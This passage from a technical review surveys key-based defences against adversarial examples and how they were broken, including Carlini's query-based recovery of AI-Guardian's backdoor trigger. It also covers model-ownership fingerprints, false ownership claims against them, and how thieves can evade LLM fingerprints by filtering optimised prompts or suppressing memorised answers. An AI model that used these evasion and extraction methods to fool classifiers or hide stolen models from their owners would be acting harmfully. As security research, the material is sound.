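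Zhu and colleagues report that this cut the average success rate of attacks from 97.3 to 3.2 percent. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 percent and prediction took 0.36 percent longer. In their threat model, the attacker knows $f$ and can compute its gradients, but does not know $t$ or $P$. The attacker can also send images to the defended model and see the logits of $g$. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to hack the server to get the trigger, and report that existing tools for detecting backdoors and inverting models failed to recover it. They acknowledge that the defender must store the trigger securely and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

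### Recovering the mask, the permutation and the pattern

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, recovered the whole secret without accessing the server's storage. This was possible because each part of the secret has a measurable effect on the models' output.

Carlini starts with the mask. The pattern replaces every pixel the mask covers before the image reaches the network, so changing one of those pixels can't change the logits. He sends an all-black image, then one image for each pixel with only that pixel turned white. If the logits are exactly the same as for the black image, the mask covers that pixel. This takes one query per pixel plus one, or 785 on MNIST.

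Carlini recovered the permutation $P$ without any queries. It is one of about 3.6 million possible orders of ten labels, but training makes it easy to find. The network is trained to output $P(y)$ when a fixed pattern covers part of an image of class $y$, so some fixed change must make it assign $P(y)$ to most images of that class. For every pair of classes, Carlini ran ten steps of PGD on $f$ to find one change that would make it classify many images of the first class as the second. Ten steps are too few for most pairs, so the search succeeds only where such a change is unusually easy to find. The easiest target for each class was the label that $P$ assigns to it.

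That leaves the pattern. The attacker builds a copy of the defence with a guessed pattern $Z'$ and adjusts the guess until the copy's logits match the server's:

$$\min_{Z'}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big\|\,g(x)-P^{-1}\big(f(M\cdot x+(1-M)\cdot Z')\big)\Big\|.$$

The server's logits are fixed numbers here, so the attacker only needs gradients through the copy. Each MNIST query returns ten logits, and by Carlini's count 78 queries are enough to determine the pattern. The attacker can reuse the queries that revealed the mask.

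The two-pixel model from the earlier sections shows the mask and pattern steps at work, leaving out the permutation. The lead of one class over the other is $3x_1+4x_2-4.3$, and the attacker knows this formula. Suppose the server secretly replaces the second pixel with 0.5. Three queries give these answers:

| Image sent | Lead returned |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2.3 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| (0, 1) | −2.3 |

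Changing the second pixel made no difference, so the mask covers it. The first answer then gives the pattern, because $4Z_2-4.3=-2.3$ means that $Z_2=0.5$.

Carlini tested each of the three steps on 100 models with random secrets, and recovered the mask, the permutation and the pattern perfectly every time. An attacker who has all three can run ordinary PGD on $g$. On the models that Zhu and colleagues released, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.25, the attack produced the chosen wrong label for 92 percent of images and reduced accuracy to zero. Carlini summarises the result as a fall in robustness from a claimed 98 percent to 8 percent. The 8 percent is apparently the share of images on which the targeted attack failed.

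This doesn't contradict the finding that existing tools could not recover the trigger. Carlini agrees that recovering a backdoor from a backdoored model is generally hard, but he could also compare $f$ with the defended version.

Limiting queries or hiding the logits would probably slow the attack without stopping it. Carlini mentions an earlier version that used no queries and worked well, though less well than the published one. Changing the secret after a leak would take a lot of computation, because the network is trained to respond to one particular trigger and the defender would have to retrain it.

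Zhu and colleagues gave Carlini their source code, discussed the defence with him and commented on drafts of his paper. They acknowledge that his attack succeeds. Carlini directed the work but had a language model, GPT-4, write all the attack code.

### Results too good to be true

Carlini chose this defence partly because he thought its published results showed it was obviously insecure. Zhu and colleagues had reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90 percent of an image would succeed less than 15 percent of the time. In a 28-by-28 digit, that would leave about 78 original pixels around the edge, where MNIST images are nearly always blank. A classifier would have to ignore almost the whole picture to still give the right answer, so it is much more likely that the attacks were failing for some other reason.

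Other results were impossible. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an $L_\infty$ budget of 1.0 allows any image to become any other, yet attacks with a budget of 2.0 reportedly succeeded no more than 30 percent of the time. One attack on MNIST succeeded 20 percent of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10 percent with a budget of 1.0. These results fail the sanity checks described earlier for detecting attacks that don't work properly.

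The original evaluation also included no attempt to extract the secret through queries, even though the whole defence depended on that secret. It included advice to users to try different patterns but no definition of the set of possible triggers, so an evaluator can't draw a fresh key at random or say how hard one would be to guess.

### Shuffling the pixels

AI-Guardian's threat model lets the attacker see the undefended network. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* proposes a scheme that reveals less. The server shuffles the pixels of every image in a secret order before classifying it, and the defender trains the network on images shuffled in the same way. The attacker knows the design and has the training data, but sees only the output label. A 784-pixel image has too many possible orders for anyone to try them all.

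The evaluation used C&W and FGSM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. It gives these error rates:

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary (%) | MNIST, shuffled (%) | Fashion, ordinary (%) | Fashion, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.50 | 11.50 |
| C&W, $L_2$ | 100.00 | 8.64 | 100.00 | 12.12 |
| C&W, $L_0$ | 100.00 | 14.53 | 100.00 | 13.48 |
| C&W, $L_\infty$ | 99.99 | 12.24 | 99.90 | 12.55 |
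| FGSM | 92.10 | 18.00 | 60.60 | 27.50 |

(The FGSM row comes from a different network, with slightly different error rates on clean images.)

FGSM is the weakest attack on the ordinary networks and the strongest on the shuffled ones. The test seems to have used examples made on an ordinary network that had to transfer to the shuffled ones, which could explain this reversal. C&W examples often fail to transfer unless the attacker raises the margin $\kappa$, and the published results don't include a range of margins. The C&W rows are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who wants the examples to transfer.

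Shuffling also leaves the adversarial examples where they were. If $S$ is the secret shuffle and $\delta$ a change to the image, then

$$\|S(x+\delta)-S(x)\|=\|S(\delta)\|=\|\delta\|,$$

because moving pixels around affects neither how many of them changed nor by how much. This holds for all three norms. Any small change that fools the network on the shuffled image therefore corresponds to an equally small change to the original. The key only hides the direction, which makes the scheme a form of gradient masking.

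A black-box attacker who follows the boundary between two labels can find a direction without learning the key. The paper leaves attacks that don't use gradients to future work, so its results don't cover this attacker.

Later versions shuffle pixels within small blocks. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) uses one secret order for every block in every image, which gives $n!$ possible keys for a block of $n$ pixels, or about 21 trillion for a four-by-four block. Its adaptive attacker guesses a key at random, shuffles the image with it, runs PGD and then reverses the shuffle. But a random order puts only one pixel in the right place on average, whatever the block size, so the attack accounts for the shuffling but uses almost no information about the key.

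*Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that a similar defence stayed robust against three adaptive attacks. One attack uses a guessed key, another averages gradients over 30 keys, and the third trains a substitute model with the attacker's own key. None of them uses the server's answers to narrow down the real key. Averaging also suits this defence poorly because the key is the same for every input, so an attacker would do better to estimate that key.

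These defences assume, as *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) states, that an attacker gets no useful information about the model as long as the key stays secret. But an attacker who can query the server gets such information even without the key. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that carefully designed adaptive attacks could bypass the previous key-based defence. It proposes using several secret versions of the layer that turns small patches of the image into numbers, and reports high robust accuracy. This might make any one key harder to estimate, but the attacker could still search directly for an input that the model misclassifies.

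### A different key for each device

Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) make a more modest claim in *Sitatapatra*. They consider a company that sells the same vision system in cheap home cameras and in cameras for bank vaults. An attacker could buy a home camera, make adversarial examples on it at leisure and use them against the bank. *Sitatapatra* tries to stop those examples from transferring by giving the two networks different keys.

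Part of the key is a rule about activations, such as $2a^2+3a+5<6$, where $a$ is the value of one activation. During training, the defender penalises activations that break the rule, and after deployment, a violation raises an alarm. Another part of the key sets random scaling factors in each layer, so that the networks' gradients differ more.

The attacker has full access to one network and none to the other. Shumailov and colleagues used the rule above for the first network and $0.1a^2-a+2<3$ for the second. On the largest network they tested, with CIFAR-10 images, the transferred examples had these effects:

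| Attack on the first network | Average $L_2$ change | Accuracy of the second network (%) | Detected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.58 | Under 1 |
| DeepFool | 0.87 | 77.27 | 7.63 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.90 | 61.09 | 0.30 |
| FGSM, budget 0.05 | 2.50 | 44.74 | 0.75 |
| C&W | 10.11 | 20.55 | 95.50 |
| C&W, high confidence | 12.63 | 15.70 | 98.60 |

Shumailov and colleagues' method detected over 95 percent of adversarial samples on this network only when the attacks made very large changes, though they claim that rate for all adversarial samples. With a budget of 0.05, plain FGSM fooled the second network more than half the time and was almost never detected.

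The C&W rows are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a well-run C&W attack. Carlini and Wagner's targeted changes on CIFAR-10 were about a thirtieth as long as the ones here. Shumailov and colleagues apparently ran the search for only 20 steps, with a learning rate of 0.5 or 1.0, so it had little chance to shrink the change. Most of the protection came from the alarm, as the keys did little to stop these examples from transferring. When transferred between two ordinary networks of this design, the same attack left 15.00 percent accuracy, compared with 20.55 percent with keys.

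Keys that are too similar gave even less protection. Examples made under $2a^2+4a+5<6$ transferred almost perfectly to a network with the rule $2a^2+3a+5<6$, though not the other way round. The caps these rules place on activations may explain this. The layers use ReLU, so their activations are never negative, and the two rules cap them at about 0.22 and 0.28 respectively. The rule $0.1a^2-a+2<3$ caps them at about 10.9. The number of possible formulas is therefore a poor guide to the number of usefully different keys.

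Different keys may also help to trace an attack. Shumailov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell which of four keyed networks had been used to produce an adversarial example. It scored 0.72 out of 1 on FGSM examples but only 0.40 on a mixture of attacks, compared with about 0.25 for random guessing.

They concede that someone who can observe a protected network's inputs and outputs can still build adversarial examples for it with standard methods, and claim only that those examples won't work on a network with a different key. Since each key requires separate training, they suggest one key for each bank and perhaps several dozen for the mass market. An attacker who bought a camera from the right batch would then have one with the same key as the target.

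### Watermarking the image at capture

A defender who controls the camera can put the secret into each image before an attacker has access to the image. In *A Watermarking-Based Framework for Protecting Deep Image Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, Sun and Yang (2021) embed secret bits in each image as the camera takes it. The server checks that the bits are intact before it passes the image to the classifier. They suggest using this for quality control in factories and for the cameras on self-driving cars.

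The method builds on JPEG, which divides a picture into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks and describes each block by 64 frequencies. A secret key selects five of the 16 lowest brightness frequencies in each block. Four of them carry one bit each, depending on whether the rounded value is odd or even, and the fifth scrambles the bits so that an attacker can't read them directly. Sun and Yang chose low frequencies because FGSM makes its largest changes there.

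Suppose a frequency has the value 37 and the rounding step is 10, so it rounds to four steps. To store an odd number, the camera changes it to five steps, or 50. If an attack then moves the value to 53, it still rounds to five steps, and the server erases the change by passing 50 to the classifier. If an attack moves it to 56, it rounds to six steps and the bit is wrong. The server rejects the image if more than 1 percent of the bits are wrong. A 512 by 512 pixel image carries 16,384 bits, so the server accepts it with up to 163 errors.

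Sun and Yang tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their attackers knew the classifier but never the key, and the adaptive ones also knew the watermarking method. PGD and FGSM almost never produced an image that both passed the check and changed the label. C&W makes smaller changes and did better:

| C&W attacker | Detected (%) | Passed and changed the label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the watermark | 34.1 | 4.7 |
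| Makes changes that survive JPEG compression | 38.4 | 25.3 |
| Restores the rounded values' last digits afterwards | 0 | 0.0 |

In the first row, the server misses two-thirds of the images, but compression has already undone most of the attacks. The attacker in the second row allows for compression and succeeds a quarter of the time. Sun and Yang could cut this to 5.8 percent by rejecting images with more than 0.25 percent of the bits wrong, but the server would then reject innocent images after less handling. Compressing a picture twice more leaves an average of 0.82 percent of its bits wrong.

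The last attacker runs the C&W search, then restores the final three binary digits at all 16 positions where a bit might be. This gets past the detector every time, but it also removes most of the change that fooled the classifier. Sun and Yang conclude that such images are harmless.

A better attack would build the restriction into the search, leaving the 16 low frequencies alone and changing only the other 48 and the colour information, where the watermark stores nothing. The server would then find every watermark bit intact, and the attacker wouldn't need the key. Carlini and Wagner had beaten the principal-components detector in the same way. Sun and Yang didn't test this attack. Compression may erase enough of the high-frequency changes to make it difficult, so only an experiment could show how small the changes could be.

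They also didn't test any attack that queries the detector. If the server reveals whether it accepts an image, an attacker could damage an image until one more error would cause a rejection, then alter one low frequency at a time. Each rejection would reveal a frequency that the key had selected. For a 512 by 512 pixel image, this would take at most about 65,000 queries, and the attacker could then freely change the low frequencies that the key had left out.

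The watermark also doesn't protect against changes to the scene itself. If someone puts an adversarial sticker on a road sign, the camera photographs the altered sign and embeds a valid watermark in the image.

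## Adversarial examples as proof of model ownership

A secret on the server can protect a model only while its owner runs it. If a thief copies the model and sells access to it, the owner can usually only send inputs to the thief's service and study the outputs. An ownership mark therefore needs inputs for which a copy gives the expected outputs and unrelated models do not.

Ordinary images are poor evidence of ownership, because any two good classifiers agree on nearly all of them. Models disagree most near the boundaries between classes, where the label depends on chance details of training, and adversarial attacks are a convenient way to find such inputs. An input should lie far enough past the boundary that a small alteration to the stolen copy doesn't change its label, but close enough that models unrelated to the owner's label it differently.

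### Frontier stitching

In *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017) move a model's decision boundary slightly at chosen points and later check whether a suspect model has the same irregularities. The owner alters images of digits with FGSM and picks 50 that the model now misclassifies and 50 that it still gets right. The owner then fine-tunes the model until it labels all 100 correctly. The first 50 push the boundary outwards in small places, and the other 50 stop it from moving too far.

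To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 digits and counts its mistakes. The inputs are so close to a boundary that Le Merrer and colleagues assume an unmarked model gets each one right with probability one half. The number of mistakes $Z$ is then like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses, and

$$P(Z\le 41)=2^{-100}\sum_{z=0}^{41}\binom{100}{z}\approx 0.044.$$

The owner therefore claims any model that makes fewer than 42 mistakes, accepting a risk of under 5 percent of accusing an unmarked one. (The paper's text allows 42 mistakes, which would raise the risk to 6.7 percent, but its algorithm requires fewer.)

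The coin-toss assumption often fails. When Le Merrer and colleagues altered the digits by only 0.025 or 0.1 per pixel, some unmarked networks were wrongly identified as copies because they still classified the digits correctly. The false matches disappeared only when the change reached 0.5, half the brightness range.

A larger problem is that the expected answers are the correct ones, so any network that resists adversarial examples looks like a marked copy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network kept 93 percent accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.3. It would probably make fewer than ten mistakes on digits that FGSM had altered by 0.25 against some other network, so the rule would classify it as stolen. Le Merrer and colleagues tested only ordinary unmarked networks. A dishonest owner wouldn't need adversarial examples because, as Liu and Zhang point out, he could submit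 inputs that every good model labels correctly.

The mark survived most attempts to remove it. A convolutional network with three quarters of its weights set to zero made fewer than four mistakes on average. But in a recurrent network, setting half the weights to zero caused about 60 mistakes and removed the mark every time, while accuracy stayed at 98.7 percent. These tests all assume the thief starts from an exact copy of the model's file. A thief can also use extraction, sending the model many inputs and training a new network on its answers. Le Merrer and colleagues left extraction to future work.

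### IPGuard

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, leave the model unchanged and record where its boundary already lies. For a random pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the owner starts from an image in class $i$ and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\max\big(Z_i(x)-Z_j(x)+k,\,0\big)+\max\Big(\max_{t\ne i,j}Z_t(x)-Z_i(x),\,0\Big).$$

The first part is the C&W loss for two classes, with $k$ as the margin. The second keeps every other class below $i$, so that the nearby boundary is the one between $i$ and $j$. The objective has no distance term because the altered image need not look like the original.

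The owner repeats this for 100 images and records the labels. The match rate is the share of the 100 on which a suspect model gives the same label, and the owner claims the model if the rate reaches a threshold. Cao and colleagues tested marks on copies altered by fine-tuning, partial retraining and pruning, and on models that had been trained independently. They also made marks with the $L_2$ version of C&W:

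| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard: lowest match rate of an altered copy (%) | 71 | 99 | 90 |
| IPGuard: highest match rate of an independent model (%) | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| C&W: lowest match rate of an altered copy (%) | 70 | 99 | 99 |
| C&W: highest match rate of an independent model (%) | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| IPGuard: time to make 100 inputs | 38 seconds | 4 minutes | 2 hours |
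| C&W: time to make 100 inputs | 5.6 hours | 8.5 hours | 34 hours |

Any threshold between 9 and 71 percent separates the two groups on CIFAR-10. C&W does about as well as IPGuard, but most of its running time goes to making the perturbation small, which doesn't help here.

Cao and colleagues didn't test IPGuard against extraction either, though they suggested that a thief might use a form of it to evade detection. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) did. Networks trained on the owner's labels matched IPGuard's mark 17.6 percent of the time and independent networks 16.3 percent, so the mark barely distinguished the two. Lukas and colleagues wrote their own version of IPGuard, and their independent networks matched more often than those in the original tests, so they may not have reproduced it exactly. The result is still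 plausible, because a network trained from scratch forms its own decision boundary, which need not share the fine detail of the original's.

### Examples that transfer only to copies

Lukas and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial examples that do survive extraction. They call an example conferrable if it fools the owner's model and models copied from it, but not models trained independently. For a target label $t$, they score an input by

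$$\text{Confer}(x;t)=\Pr_{\text{copies}}[F(x)=t]\cdot\big(1-\Pr_{\text{independent}}[F(x)=t]\big).$$

An example that fools 85 percent of copies and 42 percent of independent models scores $0.85\times0.58=0.49$. One that fools everything scores zero.

To estimate both probabilities, the owner trains 18 copies on the source model's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. The owner combines all 36 into one differentiable function and searches for a change to an input, within an $L_\infty$ budget, that raises the score. The mark includes only examples that score at least 0.95 on these models. The owner claims a suspect model that gives the expected wrong label on enough inputs, for instance at least 75 percent when the budget is 0.025.

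The high threshold is necessary because independent CIFAR-10 models gave the expected wrong label more than half the time, compared with a tenth of the time for random guessing. Lukas and colleagues partly attribute this to pairs of similar classes. A network that misclassifies an altered cat will probably call it a dog, whoever trained it. Independent models matched even more often with larger perturbation budgets. At 0.15, they matched 75 percent of the time and copies 98 percent.

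At the 0.025 budget, well-trained copies still matched about 30 points more often than independent models. In a small test on models the owner had not used to build the mark, every retrained copy matched more often than every independent model, which gives an AUC of 1.0. IPGuard's AUC was 0.63. The mark also survived fine-tuning, pruning 80 percent of the weights, and three published extraction attacks.

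Adversarial training removed the mark. When the thief trained the copy from scratch with PGD, the match rate fell to 15 percent. The copy's accuracy was 89.75 percent, slightly higher than the original's 89.30, so the thief's only drawback was the computation required. Starting from a network already trained on ImageNet also removed the mark, provided the thief had CIFAR-10 images. Lukas and colleagues report both failures and suggest that owners could add adversarially trained copies to the 18.

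### How a false accuser wins

All these tests assume that the owner made the mark honestly. They measure how often an independent model matches the mark by accident. Liu and Zhang asked how often this happens when the accuser has designed the mark to match such models.

They first put ownership disputes into a common form. The accuser has a model $F_A$ and submits inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, expected labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, any other information the scheme needs, and a cryptographic commitment. This is a short string that fixes the contents of the claim without revealing them. It covers the accuser's identity, the model and the mark, and the accuser publishes it with a trusted timestamp, for example on a public bulletin board. For a model $F$, the match rate is

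$$M(F)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}\big[F(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ y_i\neq f(x_i)\big],$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the true label. The judge accepts the claim against a suspect's model $F_S$ if four checks pass:

- $M(F_A)$ is above a threshold $T$.
- $M(F_S)$ is above $T$.
- The commitment fits the identity, model and mark that the accuser has now revealed.
- The commitment is older than any that the suspect made for $F_S$.

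Most published schemes do not mention timestamps. Liu and Zhang added them to make cheating as hard as possible. Timestamps force the accuser to commit to the evidence before the suspect's model exists, so the accuser can't query that model, see its weights or know its design when preparing the evidence.

He can still train a model of his own on similar data, make adversarial examples that transfer well, commit to them and wait. The first check passes because the examples fool his own model, and the second because they fool the suspect's model too. The third passes because he committed to these examples, and the fourth because he did so first. The timestamp proves when he made them but not how. To cheat with conferrable examples, he follows the honest procedure but leaves out the part that stops the examples from fooling independent models.

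A small calculation shows how completely this changes the odds. Suppose a mark has 100 queries and the judge requires at least 50 matches. If an independent model matches each query of an honest mark with probability 0.1, the chance that it reaches 50 is

$$\sum_{m=50}^{100}\binom{100}{m}0.1^m\,0.9^{100-m}\approx 6\times10^{-24}.$$

If the accuser's examples fool the model 60 percent of the time, the same sum with 0.6 in place of 0.1 gives 98 percent. The judge's statistics are correct in both cases, but the tiny probability of a chance match applies only to a mark that nobody designed to transfer. (The calculation also treats the queries as independent. Real match rates probably vary more from model to model.)

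Raising the threshold to 75 matches cuts this accuser's success rate to about one in a thousand, but it also lets more real thieves escape. If a thief alters a copy until it matches 70 percent of the time, a threshold of 75 catches him only 16 percent of the time, whereas a threshold of 50 would almost always catch him.

### False claims against six schemes

Liu and Zhang surveyed 16 ownership schemes and found that all of them fit this form. Eleven, including frontier stitching and BlackMarks, put a watermark into the model or its answers. The other five, including IPGuard and conferrable examples, extract a mark from a finished model. Liu and Zhang left out schemes that write a message into the weights, which they dismiss as too easy to remove.

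They made false claims under six of the schemes. Adi's scheme trains the model to give wrong labels to unrelated pictures. EWE ties the watermark to features the model needs for its ordinary work, and Li's uses marked images that look like normal ones. DAWN gives wrong answers to a few of each user's queries, so that a network trained on those answers inherits the errors. The other two were conferrable examples and dataset inference, which tests whether a suspect model responds differently to the owner's training images than to other images.

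The threshold decides how hard a false claim is. A lenient judge could set it at the highest match rate of any independent model, and a strict one at the lowest match rate of any extracted copy. Liu and Zhang consider a mixed threshold, the average over both groups, the most sensible. These are the results on CIFAR-10 when the accuser's model and the suspect's had different designs and different training images:

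| Scheme | Mixed threshold (%) | Threshold from copies (%) | Match rate in the false claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 |
| EWE | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 |
| Li | 61.5 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| DAWN | 38.5 | 76.0 | 69.3 |
| Conferrable examples | 57.5 | 87.0 | 94.3 |
| Dataset inference (a different score) | 81.4 | 72.8 | 100.0 |

(Three schemes share the figure of 94.3 because the accuser can use the same examples for all of them. EWE and DAWN dictate the wrong label, which makes transfer harder.)

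Every claim passes the mixed threshold. Liu and Zhang write that only Li's scheme resists at the strict threshold, but their table shows that DAWN resists too in this setting, with 69.3 percent, below the threshold of 76 percent. Their abstract's claim that the attacks always succeed is therefore too strong. Li's threshold of 100 percent would be hard to use in practice, because a thief could escape by changing a single answer.

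Dataset inference already fails without the attack, which makes it only slightly worse. Independent models scored up to 90 percent with an honest mark, higher than some copies did, so the method's threshold from copies is lower than its mixed threshold. Liu, Zhang and two of their co-authors had already shown in separate work that dataset inference produces false accusations when two models learn from similar data.

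In the same setting on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the five schemes that use match rates had rates between 72.6 and 87.6 percent. Liu and Zhang then trained a model on CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, and used it to claim ownership of the model behind Amazon's Rekognition service, knowing nothing about that model beyond its answers. The match rate was about 68 percent. Random answers would match half the time because the task had only two labels, but the result still passed every threshold, including the highest strict one of 59 percent, so the judge would have ruled against Amazon.

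The attack takes little compute. On CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten extra models at 18 minutes each, then attacked them all together in another 14 minutes. His own model can also be less accurate than the one he claims, since a source model with 75 percent accuracy passed all the mixed thresholds against a suspect with 86.3 percent. He needs data like the suspect's, so an owner whose training data is rare or private may be safer, but Liu and Zhang did not test that case. The examples also changed pixels by up to 16 brightness levels, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

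### Ambiguity attacks and timestamps

In an older kind of forgery, called an ambiguity attack, the forger takes somebody else's marked model and recovers its mark, adds a second one, or computes inputs that behave like a mark. Two people can then present valid evidence of owning the same model, and the judge cannot tell from the evidence who trained it.

Timestamps settle this dispute if the owner publishes a commitment before releasing the model, because the forger needs the model to make his mark and so his commitment always comes later. But the rule that the older commitment wins also favours a false accuser, who made his examples before the model existed.

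The protection also depends on owners making commitments, and Liu and Zhang knew of no existing model with a timestamp. If a model has none, an accuser can query it directly and make adversarial examples that don't have to transfer to other models. He can even use the conferrable method to make examples that fool that model and no others.

### What a judge can do

The most direct remedy is for the judge to test the mark on several independently trained networks, which cannot be copies, and reject the claim if it matches all of them. In the earlier example, a false mark would match about 60 percent of the time on each network and a genuine one about 10 percent. An accuser who makes several claims could query the judge's networks and learn to avoid them, so Liu and Zhang suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. The remedy also fails against examples that work only on the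 victim's model, which is another reason to require timestamps.

Judges could instead ask for a mathematical proof that the accuser's program followed the rules. Such a proof can't cover the choice of inputs for a watermark, which is where the cheating happens. If the mark is extracted from a finished model, the proof would have to cover the model's whole training, which would take an enormous amount of computation.

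It is better to let the judge make extracted marks. The owner commits only to the model, and the judge generates the queries if a dispute arises. The accuser then can't choose examples that transfer, though he might still manipulate the model he commits to. The owner has to train watermarks into the model, so the judge would have to choose their inputs before training. He would have to do this for every marked model, including the great majority that never come to court.

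A suspect can also make the model harder to fool. Liu and Zhang trained a CIFAR-10 model with PGD, which cut the false match rate from 94.3 to 32.5 percent and accuracy from 86.3 to 83.1 percent. The reduced match rate is still above the mixed threshold of 29 percent for Adi's watermark, so the accuser would win under that scheme, although Liu and Zhang call the training effective. The accuser could also use a larger perturbation budget, but a judge might notice the distortion.

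Adversarial training protects an innocent developer from false ownership claims under most of these schemes. But it also lets a thief erase conferrable examples, and under frontier stitching it makes an innocent model look stolen.

### Thieves who recognise the queries

A thief doesn't have to remove the mark if he can recognise the owner's queries and either refuse them or answer at random. Lukas and colleagues tested this with a detector trained to separate clean images from adversarial examples made with FGSM, PGD and the $L_\infty$ version of C&W. At perturbation budgets up to 0.025, the detector's AUC on conferrable examples was only 0.67, so a thief who wanted to catch most of the owner's queries would also have to turn away many paying customers.

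But the detector never saw a conferrable example during training. The threat model gives the thief the source model and similar data, so he could make thousands of conferrable examples with the published method and train the detector on them. The AUC of 0.67 therefore measures detection by a thief who doesn't know which scheme the owner uses.

Here the owner is in the position of an attacker trying to get past a detector, and adaptive attackers have usually succeeded. But the timestamp that protects against ambiguity attacks fixes the owner's queries before the owner knows what detector the thief will build, so the owner can't adapt them. Marks generated during a dispute avoid this problem.

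### Optimised prompts for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For its first token, it works like a classifier whose input is the prompt and whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. The model's owner can therefore search for adversarial prompts, but cannot change a word slightly the way they could change a pixel. The usual search method, greedy coordinate gradient, replaces one token in the prompt at a time with the candidate that most reduces the loss.

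*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) credits TRAP (Gubri and colleagues, 2024) with first using adversarial prompts to identify language models. The owner optimises a short suffix to a prompt until the model answers with a secret number. A suspect model that gives the same number is probably a copy. A model picking a three-digit number at random would match, on average, once in a thousand prompts.

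LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, asks for much less than an exact answer. Each prompt tells the model to output a random word and ends with an optimised suffix that makes it slightly prefer one randomly chosen token, $w^+$, to another, $w^-$. With $z^+$ and $z^-$ as their logits and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, the search minimises

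$$-\log\sigma(z^+-z^-)+\alpha\,|z^+-z^-|+\beta\max\Big(0,\;\log\!\!\sum_{k\neq w^+,w^-}\!\! e^{z_k}-z^+\Big).$$

The first term rewards a preference for $w^+$, and the second keeps that preference small. Their sum is lowest when $z^+-z^-=\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, as long as $\alpha$ is below one half. With $\alpha=0.1$, $w^+$ would be nine times as likely as $w^-$. This gap has the same role as the margin $k$ in IPGuard, which shares an author with LLMPrint. The last term becomes zero once $w^+$ is more likely than all the tokens outside the pair combined, which makes an unrelated word less likely to overtake it when somebody modifies the model.

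To check a suspect model, the owner counts how many of the preferences it shares with the original. If the service reveals token probabilities, the owner reads the preferences from those. Otherwise, the owner sends each prompt many times. The owner sets the threshold for a match using models known to be unrelated. Hu and colleagues tested the method on five base models and 693 variants that had been trained further or compressed. They report high detection rates with almost no false accusations, and better results than TRAP or IPGuard. Most of the variants the method missed had become much worse at standard tasks, so a thief would have little reason to want them.

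These variants came from ordinary modification, not attempts to escape detection. The results are good evidence that the mark survives normal use, but little evidence that it would survive a thief who knows the owner is looking for it.

### When the thief knows the scheme

Nasery and colleagues tested ten other schemes against a thief who has the marked model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but not the secret choices behind the owner's queries. The thief must keep the model useful to customers and has no equally good model to rewrite its answers. They adapted an attack to each scheme and made nearly all the owner's queries fail for nine of the ten, with little loss of quality. They say in the abstract that the attacks bypass all ten completely, which overstates the result for the tenth.

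Optimised prompts fail because they don't look like human writing. The search optimises only for the model's answer, so it produces strings of unrelated word fragments, often in several languages. The thief can use a small language model to measure how improbable each incoming prompt is and refuse the most improbable ones. This separated one scheme's prompts from real users' questions almost perfectly. Neither TRAP nor LLMPrint was among the ten, but both use the same kind of search, so their suffixes would probably stand out too. An owner could add a penalty for unnatural text, but Nasery and colleagues expect this to make the marks less effective.

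Other schemes avoid strange prompts by training the model to give a memorised answer to a natural-sounding question. A thief can suppress this answer because the model gives memorised words unusually high probability. He can block the most likely words only where their probability is that high, and leave other answers alone. Owners can defeat the simplest version of this attack by searching the whole reply for a keyword instead of expecting an exact string, but stronger versions also block words that recur across several possible replies. Training the answer in less firmly would lower its probability, but further training would then erase it more easily.

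The scheme that held up best is the domain-specific watermark, which Gloaguen and colleagues proposed in 2025. It is a kind of semantically conditioned watermark, meaning that it depends on the subject of the question. On a chosen subject, such as medicine or mathematics, the model slightly favours certain words after certain others, according to a secret list. The owner asks ordinary questions on that subject and tests whether the favoured pairs appear more often than expected by chance. A thief has no fixed answer to recognise and can't filter out the questions without refusing real customers.

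Nasery and colleagues still made 65 percent of the owner's queries fail. The watermark had leaked into other subjects, so they could compare the model's word choices with those of an unmarked model and work out part of the secret list. But an owner does not need every query to succeed. If an unmarked model passed the test on one query in a hundred, 35 passes out of 100 would be overwhelming evidence of copying. The remaining danger is that all the answers depend on the same list, so a thief who learned more of it would weaken every query.

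## Certificates and digital signatures

So far, the evidence for each scheme has come from attacks people have tried. A proof can also cover attacks nobody has thought of, if its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that some classifiers resist small changes to an image, and cryptographers have proved under standard assumptions that digital signatures are hard to forge. Others have since built signatures into neural networks to gain that security.

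### A radius that no attack can beat

Randomised smoothing, which Authority Backdoor's second design used, turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

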